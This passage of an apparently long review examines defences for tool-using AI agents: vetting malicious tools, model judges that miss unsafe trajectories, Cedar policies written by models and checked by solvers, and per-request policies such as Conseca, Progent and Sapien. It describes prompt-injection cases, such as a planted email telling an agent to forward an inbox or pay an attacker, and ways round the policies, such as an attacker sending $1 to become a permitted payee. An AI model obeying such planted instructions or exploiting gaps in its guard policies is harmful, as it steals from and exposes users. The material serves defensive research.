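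This is one of the few attempts to measure how much such an analysis leaves out, but the measure is rough. The list came from the same method as the analysis under test. A program counted a principle as present if the analysis matched certain word patterns, so an analysis could get credit for mentioning a topic without addressing it properly. When Tetteh and colleagues compared the program with a model judge, the two agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.39 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

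### Vetting tools that hide what they do

A careful critique can still fail if the tool's description is false. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) uses a test set of 16 tools built for the Model Context Protocol. Eight are harmless, and the other eight are copies of real open-source tools that keep their original descriptions but have malicious behaviour added, such as sending database records to a remote server. Because Ravindran and Deochake know which tools are malicious, they can count the ones a reviewer misses.

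They compared three ways of deciding whether to admit a tool. The first is a logic program, in which a solver derives a verdict from rules such as "reject a tool that combines shell execution with network access". The second is a heuristic score computed by ordinary code. The third is a language model, gpt-oss-120b, which follows a written policy. All three receive the same facts about each tool, added in four stages: the tool's description, a record of its calls to the operating system, its observed effects in a mock environment, and an analysis of its source code. The table shows how often each method was right, counting only an outright rejection as a verdict of malicious.

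| Evidence | Logic program | Heuristic score | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| With operating-system calls | 81% | 81% | 63% |
| With observed effects | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| With source code | 81% | 69% | 81% |

Using only tool descriptions, no method did better than chance. The logic program and the heuristic score each rejected five malicious tools and five harmless ones. The language model rejected none, although it attached warnings to five of the malicious tools. These results are expected when malicious copies have the same descriptions as honest tools. The same limitation applies to any critique based only on descriptions, including the one sketched earlier for the office agent.

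Once the observed effects were available, all three methods rejected six of the eight malicious tools and none of the harmless ones. They admitted the other two malicious tools with a restriction or a warning. The restrictions are weak evidence that a tool is malicious, because the logic program also restricted all eight harmless tools.

Checking the source code revealed more dangers but also caused more false alarms. The logic program and the language model each caught a seventh malicious tool but rejected two harmless ones, and the heuristic score caught all eight but rejected five. One of the harmless tools that the language model rejected was a terminal controller, whose purpose is to run commands and capture the screen, both of which are dangerous abilities.

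Ravindran and Deochake then tested decisions about tool use in 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. In a typical multi-step case, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Each tool is harmless alone, but together they can carry private records to an outside service. All three methods judged every scenario correctly. Ravindran and Deochake caution that they designed the scenarios alongside the policy, so the perfect score shows mainly that the methods implement the policy as intended.

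The language model relied heavily on that policy, in which people had specified the dangerous combinations. When Ravindran and Deochake removed the explicit rules and the table of risky combinations from its prompt but left the facts about the tools, it got only 15 of the 20 scenarios right, letting one dangerous scenario through and blocking four harmless ones. The published scores imply that only six scenarios were harmless, so it blocked two-thirds of them. The heuristic score also depended on its rules for combinations. Without them, it still judged every individual call correctly but missed four dangerous workflows.

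### Whether people confirm what models report

A test can show that a file disappeared, but someone still has to judge whether its deletion was a failure. Researchers often have a second model judge this and compare a sample of its judgements with people's.

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind in which a language model simulates the agent's tools. When the agent calls `send_money`, the model writes the reply a bank might send, so researchers can test the agent on dangerous tasks without building the tools or risking real money. Another model then checks the trajectory for failures. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it identified would be valid in the real world.

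Chen and Cong object that a model also wrote the specifications of ToolEmu's tools, including some tools that do not exist, and that ToolEmu takes its ground truth from a vote among people rather than from observed effects. AgentGuard therefore executes its tests. Execution works well for harms that leave a trace, such as an overwritten file, but helps little in deciding whether an email disclosed too much.

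In *OPENAGENTSAFETY*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 356 tasks in a sandbox with real tools, including a browser, a file system and a command line. For each task, a script checked the final state of the system for specific damage. GPT-4.1 also read the trajectory and labeled it safe, unsafe or failed, where "failed" means the agent got stuck before it reached the dangerous part of the task.

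To check the model judge, two expert annotators labelled 100 trajectories from an agent running on GPT-4o. They agreed with each other 94% of the time. The table compares their labels with those of GPT-4.1 and of a smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge agent safety.

| Rater | Safe | Unsafe | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert annotators | 7.6% | 71.7% | 20.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.7% | 35.9% | 42.4% |
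| Fine-tuned judge | 18.5% | 81.5% | no such label |

GPT-4.1 labelled half as many trajectories unsafe as the experts did, so it must have missed at least half of those they considered unsafe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found two patterns in its errors, both of which make an agent look safer than it is. GPT-4.1 often overlooked harm that the agent never acknowledged in words, such as when an agent made the tool calls to carry out an unsafe request without saying it would. It also treated superficial problems, such as a login error, as a sign that the agent had failed, even when the agent recovered and went on to do harm.

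The fine-tuned judge agreed more closely with the experts, but it still disagreed with them on 26.0% of the trajectories that reached the dangerous part of the task. The experts considered 90.4% of those trajectories unsafe, so a judge that always answered "unsafe" would have disagreed on only 9.6%.

Depending on the agent's model, GPT-4.1 rated the trajectory safe in 6% to 15% of tasks where a script had found actual damage. These tasks often involved credentials. The scripts, however, cannot detect unsafe attempts that failed. For the GPT-4o agent, the scripts found unsafe behaviour in 32.6% of the tasks that reached the dangerous part, while GPT-4.1 found it in 65.8%.

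Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, report much better results and claim human-level accuracy. Their system gives a model judge a memory of past cases. The model first summarises the setting, the risk and the agent's behaviour in each recorded trajectory. A clustering program groups similar records and picks one representative from each group. The model receives the correct human label for each representative and writes out the reasoning that leads to that label. To judge a new trajectory, the model retrieves the three most similar cases and follows their reasoning.

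On R-Judge, an existing set of 564 labelled records, 24 such cases raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 81.2% to 96.1%. Asking the model to reason in writing without similar cases lowered its accuracy to 77.8%. Luo and colleagues explain that, without guidance, the model tends to dwell on unlikely risks and raise false alarms. The later critiques of the shoplifting answer similarly listed faults that weren't there.

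Experts in language-model safety independently labelled 50 records from each of six datasets for comparison with AgentAuditor. AgentAuditor matched or came close to the experts' average accuracy on three datasets: R-Judge (96.1% against the experts' 95.7%), AgentHarm (99.4% against 99.3%) and a set of security cases (93.2% against 94.3%). It was less accurate on the other three, including the researchers' own set of safety cases, where it scored 90.9% and the experts 94.0%. Because the experts labelled only 50 records per dataset, gaps of about a point are weak evidence that either was more accurate.

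The results differ from OpenAgentSafety's partly because Luo and colleagues' judge chooses only between safe and unsafe, so it cannot mistake harm for a failed task. Luo and colleagues also removed invalid records and balanced their datasets, whereas Vijayvargiya and colleagues sampled one agent's trajectories at random. Without any memory, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.0% of Luo and colleagues' safety cases, but it agreed with the experts on only 60.9% of the OpenAgentSafety trajectories.

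The other part of the explanation is the memory, which raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the safety cases to 86.9%. The remembered cases came from the same dataset as the test cases and were labelled by the same standard, so the judge could learn from them how the annotators separated safe cases from unsafe ones. When Luo and colleagues built Gemini's memory from R-Judge instead, its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 86.1% on their safety cases and from 93.2% to 85.1% on their security cases. Both results were still well above its accuracy without a memory (67.8% and 72.3%). Reversing six of the 24 R-Judge labels did more damage, lowering accuracy to 83.3% and removing most of the gain. A developer with a new set of tools has no labelled trajectories for them, so the lower, cross-dataset figures are the better guide.

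Studies with newer judges report agreement rates between these extremes. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, pairs of annotators often disagreed, but when they agreed, GPT-5.4 gave the same label 85.2% of the time. In *DailySafe* (2026), which covers everyday conversations with text and images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched people's safety judgements on 269 of 300 trajectories (89.7%). The reviewers inspected each disagreement before settling the final labels, which may have raised that figure.

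The direction of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. *iOSWorld* (2026) compared a model judge with people on whether phone agents had met the requirements of their tasks. The judge made 148 errors, of which 79 were too lenient and 69 too strict. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average score, but GPT-4.1 mostly erred in OpenAgentSafety by missing harm. When a judge assesses a single tool, nothing offsets an error, and one lenient verdict is enough to leave a dangerous tool unrestricted.

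### Failures missing from the list

All of these comparisons start with a workflow, a tool or a recorded trajectory that a model or a person has already put forward. They can show whether a reported failure is real (precision). To measure whether a list of failures is complete (recall), a researcher needs to know what failures exist from a source other than the model's list.

AgentGuard and ToolEmu have no such independent count. A model chose the workflows in AgentGuard, and ToolEmu's reviewers checked failures that a model had flagged. OpenAgentSafety and AgentAuditor do count the unsafe cases a model misses, but only in trajectories where any harm is already recorded. A model auditing an unfamiliar set of tools has to come up with the trajectory first. GPT-4.1 missed at least half the unsafe cases in the easier task of judging recorded trajectories, which is a poor sign for the harder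 task, although nobody has measured how closely the two skills are related.

ToolGuardian comes closest to an answer because Ravindran and Deochake planted the malicious behaviour themselves. Given all the evidence, the language model rejected seven of the eight malicious tools. With so few tools, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 47% to over 99%. Even that interval assumes the tools are independent, but three of the eight are versions of the same GitHub program. The model also had to give only one verdict on each tool, under a policy written with such attacks in mind, whereas STPA and AgentGuard's first phase require a list of the ways a non-malicious tool could cause harm. Ravindran and Deochake warn that their rules do not prove the policy is complete.

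A direct test of completeness would take a set of non-malicious tools that several experts had already audited independently and count how many of the experts' failure modes the model also found. None of these studies did this. AgentGuard adds a restriction only where it has confirmed a failure, so any tool the search misses keeps its full permissions. Without a measure of completeness, it is safer to give every tool conservative default permissions and loosen them after review.

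## Formal checks on rules that a model has written

Most of AgentGuard's rules failed because GPT-4o referred to labels that did not exist. Software can catch this mistake without any information about a rule's purpose. Other systems have the model write rules in a language designed for such checks. Several use Cedar, an open-source language from AWS (Amazon's cloud-computing business) for specifying who may do what. Cedar allows a request if at least one `permit` rule applies to it and no `forbid` rule does. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a commercial service that converts plain-language rules into Cedar and checks each of an agent's tool calls against them.

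### From a principle to a Cedar rule

In Cedar, the office agent's payment default might look like this:

```
permit (principal, action, resource);

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_money", resource)
unless {
    context.payee_named_by_user &&
    context.amount_named_by_user
};
```

The `permit` rule allows every call, and the `forbid` rule makes an exception for payments. A more cautious designer would permit only selected tools, and Cedar would then deny the rest.

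Cedar can check these rules against a schema, which lists the tools and the facts that rules may mention. If the model wrote `send_cash` instead of `send_money`, the check would fail because no such action exists. If the model wrote `||` (or) instead of `&&` (and), the rule would pass the check but would allow a payment to anyone as long as the user had named an amount.

Cedar has no record of the conversation, so it can't determine whether the user named the payee. Other software has to do that and set `payee_named_by_user` to true or false before Cedar evaluates the call. Although the rule is exact, its reliability depends on that software setting the value correctly.

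### A generator and two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) describe a pipeline that produces such rules. They work at Sondera, which released the software.

1. **Inputs.** The pipeline takes the agent's instructions, the definitions of its tools and any written policy documents.
2. **Schema.** Ordinary code builds the Cedar schema from the tool definitions, so the model cannot add tools of its own.
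3. **Draft.** A model, Gemini 3 Pro, writes a set of Cedar rules.
4. **Deterministic critic.** Cedar's own tools check the syntax and the schema. They also look for rules that contradict each other and rules that can never have any effect, such as one that applies only to payments both above $500 and below $100. The model gets the error messages and can try again up to three times.
5. **Model critic.** A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, using a scoring rubric, and then verifies its own judgement. Its objections also go back to the generator.
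6. **Enforcement.** Software outside the agent evaluates each tool call. If that software fails, it blocks the call.

Mondl and colleagues point out that an attacker cannot persuade this software to break its rules, because it does not interpret text as a language model does. The facts it relies on are easier to influence. In the published rule set, a program decides whether the user asked for urgency by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent" and "asap". Whether the user has confirmed a patient's allergies also depends on a search, for words such as "checked", "verified" and "none", so an answer to an unrelated question might count as confirmation.

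### A policy written by models and enforced by hand-written code

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on a policy from an earlier study by Hong, She and colleagues, *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026). That study used MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in which an agent looks up and updates electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements from a description of the agent and its tools. An automated version of STPA, the hazard analysis described earlier, then produced 5,138 candidates. Hong and colleagues sampled and merged these down to 38, for a total of 88 requirements.

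Hong and colleagues set aside 31 of the 88 as unusable rules for an agent, some because they described the wider system (for example, how it should store data) and others because the available tools made them impossible. They judged that code could enforce 34 of the remaining 57. The other 23 concerned matters such as a neutral tone, which code cannot check. Hong and colleagues wrote code for 23 of the 34. Of the 11 left, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

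They also studied two benchmarks with their own policies, τ²-Bench for airline customer service and CAR-bench for an in-car assistant. Across all three benchmarks, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%), nearly always through simple checks, such as whether the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The table shows how agents performed with and without the hand-written checks.

| Benchmark | Agent's model | Runs with a violation, no checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
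|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench | GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench | GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks on, the violation rate was 0% everywhere, but only because Hong and colleagues count violations with the same code that blocks them. CAR-bench's own policy score is somewhat more independent, since it relies partly on a model judge, and it rose from 0.83 to 0.97.

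The utility results are more informative. Hong and colleagues suggest that utility rose because a blocked call returns an error stating the requirement, so the agent can correct itself instead of finishing with a wrong result. The gains on τ²-Bench could be due to chance. On MedAgentBench, the agent completed 64% of tasks when it had only two generic tools for reading and writing records, and the checks did not significantly improve on that figure. A model played the user in these tests, and a real doctor may be less patient with requests for confirmation.

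### Replaying the medical records test

Mondl and colleagues gave the same 88 requirements to their pipeline. They tested the resulting rules by replaying recorded trajectories and counting how many Cedar would have blocked, without running an agent under the rules. The table covers only trajectories in which the agent tried to write to a medical record. In the adversarial tasks, the user tries to manipulate the agent into breaking a requirement.

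| Tools in the recorded run | Ordinary tasks blocked | Adversarial tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic tools | 89 of 89 | 34 of 34 |
| Specific tools | 79 of 84 | 33 of 33 |
| Specific tools with Hong and colleagues' checks | 85 of 86 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues read these figures as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-written checks. But a single rule forbidding all writes would have scored 259 out of 259 on the ordinary tasks, and the generated rules scored 253. The agents may have broken some requirement in nearly every trajectory with a write, since the policy is long and they often skipped steps, or the rules may block nearly every write regardless of what the agent does. To tell which, someone would have to label the writes that complied with the policy and count how many the rules blocked, which would give a false-positive rate. A replay also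 cannot measure utility, because the recorded agent never finds out that a call was blocked.

Two rules on confirmation were among the rules that Cedar triggered most often, at 416 times each. Both depend on the same fact, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has then confirmed the write. The identical counts suggest that this fact was almost always false and that the block rate mainly measures a missing confirmation step. A live agent could respond to the block by asking the user for confirmation and trying again. The replay therefore shows neither that the rules would ruin the agent's work nor that they cover the policy well.

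Another rule, triggered 280 times, forbids any order for a test or procedure whose stated priority is not "stat" (immediate). A separate rule forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency. If the user did not ask for urgency, an order can satisfy both rules only by leaving the priority out. A check for contradictions would pass this pair because such an order is possible, but probably no one wanted this result.

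The "stat" rule did not come from the written policy. Of the 39 restrictions in the published set, 19 are labelled as coming from the policy text and the other 20 as coming from Hong and colleagues' human-written code. Claude Opus 4.7 translated that code into Cedar to make the comparison fair.

The claim of wider coverage depends on Cedar's block rate being higher than Hong and colleagues' violation rate, but with the generic tools it was lower on ordinary tasks, at 30.3% against 39.0%. The rules also blocked reading. In the ordinary runs with specific tools, Cedar blocked 173 of 300 trajectories, and only 79 of those included a write. The other 94 were among the 216 trajectories without a write, although Mondl and colleagues say that such trajectories cannot be blocked. One rule that affects reading forbids the agent to request more than 50 records at once, a limit that Mondl and colleagues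 chose.

Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that developers may switch protections off if the rules are too restrictive. AWS offers a mode that logs each decision without enforcing it. A developer can then see which calls a new rule would have blocked in ordinary use, but someone still has to judge which of those calls were harmless.

### Searching for a counterexample

Cedar's syntax and schema checks show whether a rule is well formed. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, can also check what the rules allow. *ActGov* uses the solver Z3 while a model drafts the rules.

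The model proposes rules from descriptions of the tools, then revises them using recorded runs. Harmless runs that the rules would block reveal rules that are too strict, and successful attacks reveal missing rules. The rules refer to a fixed list of facts about each call, such as whether the tool sends something outside the system and where an argument came from. Because each fact has a limited number of possible values, the solver can check every combination.

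People also write down safety assertions, conditions that the rules must never violate. For the office agent, one might be that the software never allows a payment to a payee taken from untrusted content. The solver then looks for a combination of facts `r` and a decision `v` (allow or deny) such that

`Domain(r) and Policy(r, v) and not Assertion(r, v)`

`Domain(r)` means that the combination `r` is possible, and `Policy(r, v)` means that the rules produce decision `v` for it. Suppose a draft rule allows `send_money` whenever the user has asked the agent to pay a bill. The solver would find a case in which the user asked for a payment, the payee came from a stranger's email and the decision was to allow. The model then has to repair the rules, and the solver searches again. Once the solver finds no counterexample to any assertion, an administrator reviews the rules and the system freezes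 them.

In the main experiment, GPT-5.5 revised the rules over ten rounds with human review. The researchers built separate rule sets for AgentDojo and for AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in which agents often must follow legitimate instructions from outside content. Each cell in the table gives the figure without a defence, then the figure with ActGov. The utility figures cover tasks without an attack.

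| Agent's model | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo utility | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% → 0% | 85.7% → 71.4% | 4.6% → 0.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% → 0% | 85.7% → 73.5% | 3.6% → 0.4% | 65.0% → 61.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% → 0% | 87.8% → 75.5% | 8.6% → 0.7% | 76.7% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.6% → 0% | 65.3% → 61.2% | 11.1% → 0.7% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

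ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks, but few had succeeded without it, and some agents completed far fewer tasks with it. The utility figures for AgentDyn may also make ActGov look better than it is. They are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests the test covered all 60 tasks, probably including some whose harmless runs had helped shape the rules.

The researchers also removed the human review and cut the process to five rounds on half the training data. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, attack success on AgentDyn stayed at or below 0.7%. Utility had been 60.0% in the main experiment. It was 53.3% in this one when DeepSeek-v4-pro also wrote the rules, and about 30% when either of two other models wrote them. The experiment does not show how much the human review contributed, because the rule-writing model, the number of rounds and the amount of data also changed.

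Utility fell much further when the researchers used each benchmark's rules on the other. No attacks succeeded in either case, but the agent completed only 10.0% of AgentDyn tasks under the AgentDojo rules and 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks under the AgentDyn rules. Some rules, such as one about reading an account balance after a payment, are clearly fitted to their benchmark. A developer with a new set of tools can expect results closer to these until they have revised the rules on harmless runs with those tools.

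### What a proof establishes

When the solver finds no counterexample, no combination of facts can make the rules violate the listed assertions. This is a stronger guarantee than passing a set of tests, which covers only the cases someone thought to include. But the proof doesn't establish that the recorded facts are true, and in ActGov a model supplies some of them while the agent runs, including where an argument came from. If the model records a stranger's account number as one the user supplied, the verified rules can allow a payment to that account.

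The proof also doesn't cover harms that no assertion mentions, and rules that deny every call satisfy any assertion of the form "never allow this".

Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, address that weakness by fixing two limits before a model writes the policy. A ceiling is the most that the policy may allow, and a floor is what it must allow:

`floor ⊆ allowed requests ⊆ ceiling`

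For `send_money`, the ceiling might be payments the user has authorised, in the current request or through a standing authorisation, and the floor might include the monthly rent. Rules that denied every payment would fail the floor. When a draft fails, the solver usually returns a specific request that the rules wrongly allow or deny, so the model can tighten or loosen them accordingly.

A reviewer, either a person or a model, approves small statements of what each sentence in the requirements means, and software calculates the floors and ceilings from them. In 200 cases with an independently prepared correct policy, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the correct one in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The difference is good evidence for settling what the requirements mean before writing the policy, although 22 of AutoCedar's policies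 were still wrong.

Some errors in the schema can get past all the later checks. In one example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician lets "band members" download her album. If the schema records only that someone has the role "band member", members of any band can download it. The floors, the ceilings and the policy all use the schema's vocabulary, so they will all contain the same error, and comparing them won't reveal it. Someone has to notice it when reviewing the schema.

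Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) measured in *RAISE* how often valid rules are wrong. They gave recent models 375 sets of requirements and asked for a Cedar policy for each, in a single attempt. GPT-6 Astra wrote valid Cedar in 97.9% of cases, but only 33.6% of its policies passed every floor and ceiling check. Claude Opus 5 wrote valid Cedar every time and passed all the checks in 30.7% of cases. Smaller models that Zhou and colleagues trained for this task passed all the checks in at most 48% of cases.

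In one of their examples, finance managers may pay only during business hours, and only for approved invoices unless they are on the corporate network. A model can easily write the network exception as a separate `permit` rule. The result is valid, but it also lets managers on the network pay at midnight.

AutoCedar generated the checks in this experiment from synthetic requirements, so some of the failures may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the gap between valid and correct rules is so large that ambiguity probably doesn't explain most of it. In Mondl and colleagues' pipeline, the deterministic critic mostly tests whether rules are valid and consistent, while the model critic handles the harder question of whether they match the text.

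### Shared blind spots

A critic is most useful when its mistakes differ from the author's. Suppose a model misreads 10 of 100 requirements. A critic that independently misses a fifth of such errors will miss two, but a critic that misreads the same requirements in the same way will miss all 10.

The Cedar pipeline uses Gemini 3 Pro as the author and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the critic, and both come from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are substantially more alike when the models share a developer or a basic architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, so a stronger critic may catch more mistakes but still miss those it shares with the author.

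Adding more critics helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two judges in a group of ten models. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

`10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5`

Using a different type of model as the critic does not guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with general language models, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. These studies concern other kinds of judgement, and Mondl and colleagues give no error rate for their model critic. We therefore don't know how often a critic shares an author's misreading of an access rule, but there is little reason to assume that the critic's errors are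 independent of the author's.

Deterministic checks catch the errors they cover, such as invented tools, without relying on a model's judgement. Solvers can also help check a rule's meaning by comparing several versions of it. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a model translates the same medical device requirement several times, and disagreement between the versions exposes hidden ambiguity. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) similarly has several generators translate a requirement and uses the differences in meaning to guide them to a common version. Ambiguity is common in this work. *NeuroSTAR* reports removing 48% of the data in existing benchmarks because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. However, comparing versions can't reveal a misreading that they all share.

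People can read a Cedar rule without working out everything it allows, which weakens Mondl and colleagues' argument that human readers can catch what the models missed. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) had people review changes to access policies. On the hardest part of the task, their accuracy was 39%. It rose to 93% when they also had a summary of the requests each policy allowed, which software had calculated from the policy and a model had simplified. A model's own explanation would be a poor substitute, because the researchers found that models describe policies fluently but misjudge what they permit. For the payment rule with `||` in place of `&&`, a calculated summary would include payments to payees the user never named, which a reviewer is more likely to notice than the wrong symbol.

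## Benchmark experiments on safeguards generated for each task

The rules in the previous section stay the same for every request. That suits an agent with one job, such as updating medical records, but a general-purpose assistant needs different permissions for different requests. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `send_money`. The agent needs the tool when the user says "refund the person who sent me money last week", but a payment is theft when the user says "summarize my inbox". A fixed default that permits payments leaves the inbox task open to prompt injection, and one that forbids them makes refunds impossible. Requiring the user's approval for every payment avoids both problems but adds to approval fatigue. Several research groups have instead used a model to write a new policy for each request.

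### Writing the policy before the agent reads anything

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposed this approach in a system called Conseca. When a request arrives, a model writes a policy based on the request, the tools' documentation and some context that the developer trusts. It does this before the agent starts reading emails and files. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, as in ToolFence.

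In one example, Alice asks the agent to answer any urgent work emails. The policy allows `send_email` only if Alice is the sender, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains the word "urgent". It forbids `delete_email`. The model gives a reason for each rule in plain language, so that a user can approve the policy beforehand or an expert can audit it later. However, the policy would block a reply with the subject "Re: server down", even if the email was urgent.

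The developer has to decide which context to trust. Trusting more context allows a tighter policy but gives an attacker more ways to influence it. In their prototype, Tsai and Bagdasarian trusted email addresses and file names, although they note that an email address can be long enough to contain instructions.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a prototype of Conseca on 20 tasks with files and email, running each task five times. The agent completed 14.0 tasks on average with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, in which the user had asked the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The experiment shows that the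 idea can work but not how reliably, because it used only one attack and 20 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves.

The exception shows a basic limit of the approach. When a user tells the agent to follow instructions in an email, the model writing the policy has not read that email, so it cannot predict which actions the email will require.

### Updating the policy during a task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model revise the policy as the agent works. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool, depending on the call's arguments. The software applies forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. When it blocks a call, it sends the agent an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

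Suppose the user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails on Slack, a messaging service, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post messages. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model restricts posts to that name. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and a model misled by it might propose allowing `send_email` as well.

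Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one. If `A(P)` is the set of calls that policy `P` allows, the software accepts a new policy `P'` automatically only when

`A(P') ⊆ A(P)`

A solver checks this condition. An update that would allow any new call needs approval, and the developer can approve all such updates, refuse them all or refer them to a person. In the AgentDojo experiments, only 6% of updates needed approval.

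With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial policy alone reduced it to 2.5%. On Agent Security Bench, another set of prompt-injection tests, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, while rules the researchers wrote by hand reduced it to 0%.

In these main tests the software approved every expansion, to represent a careless user, so the low attack rates did not depend on anyone refusing an update. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that malicious tool results may lead Progent's update mechanism to relax its constraints, and that the solver prevents this only if the approver refuses the update. When Shi and colleagues tried attacks that told the policy writer to allow the attacker's tools, the attack success rate rose only slightly.

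When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject a malicious address. The result therefore doesn't show how ordinary users would respond to the same prompts.

### Three policies for one refund

Suppose Ana sent the user $400 last week. The user asks the agent to refund the money but doesn't name Ana, and an attacker has planted an instruction to pay Mallory instead.

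The simplest policy is a list of allowed tools, here `list_transactions` and `send_money`. It stops the agent from emailing the user's records to someone, but a hijacked agent can still send Mallory any amount.

A policy can also limit a tool call's arguments. But the request doesn't mention Ana or $400, so a model that has seen only the request cannot put them in a rule. The model could limit each payment to $500, but the agent could still pay Mallory that amount, and repeatedly if the rules check each call separately. Progent could restrict the payee after the agent has read the transactions. But if planted text led the model to allow payments only to Mallory, the solver would accept the update automatically, because the earlier policy allowed payments to anyone.

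A Sapien policy can use what the agent has read without having a model rewrite the rules. For the refund, it might look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
send_money(
    recipient=PREDICATE(sent_money_last_week),
    amount=PREDICATE(received_last_week)
)
```

The dot means "followed by", and `@history` stores the result of the first call. Before the agent starts, the model writes the two predicates as short Python functions that compare the payee and the amount with the stored transactions. The software then blocks any payment attempted before the agent has read the transactions, any payment to someone who is not in them, and any second payment.

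Mallory can get around this policy by sending the user $1, since she then appears in the transactions as a valid payee. Because each predicate checks only one argument, the policy would also accept Ana's $400 as the amount, so a hijacked agent could send $400 to Mallory. A stricter policy could refuse to pay if more than one person sent money that week. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in a request to "reply to Bob" when the inbox contains emails from two people called Bob.

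*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, reports a related problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its checks stopped the malicious calls in every attack the benchmark counted as successful. Some injected payments to the user's existing payees still went through, but the benchmark did not count these as successful attacks.

### Sapien on longer tasks

The model that writes a Sapien policy receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation. It drafts a policy, then checks the draft against a list of common mistakes. A policy can require calls in a certain order, allow alternatives or repetition, and let the agent switch between independent subtasks. If the software blocks a call, it reports the failed condition to the agent.

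Users sometimes leave part of a task to a document, as in "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob". For these requests, the policy permits the agent to fetch the page and leaves the rest blank. After the agent fetches the page, the model fills in the rest of the policy based on the page's contents. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence the policy, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to trust the page as if its text were part of the request.

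Code cannot check some conditions. If the user asks the agent to summarise some notes and email the summary to Alice, a rule can restrict the recipient to Alice but cannot check whether the summary is accurate. Sapien can send a separate model a yes-or-no question about the notes and the summary. Planted text might mislead that model, but the rule would still allow the email to go only to Alice.

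### Assuming the agent is already hijacked

Tiffany and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls the agent, so that they can measure the policy separately from the agent's own resistance to attacks. They then check whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. By this measure, an agent with no policy rules out 0% of attacks.

The analysis also assumes that every yes-or-no check by a model gives the answer the attacker wants, and that any part of a policy written from attacker-controlled text allows everything. To decide each case, the researchers used four checks:

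1. **Required tools.** If the policy forbids a tool that the attack needs, it rules out the attack.
2. **Replay.** If the policy permits the reference attack that AgentDojo supplies, the attack succeeds.
3. **Search.** Gemini 3.8 Flash receives the policy and the attacker's goal and looks for a sequence of permitted calls that achieves it.
4. **Manual review.** The researchers decide the remaining cases themselves.

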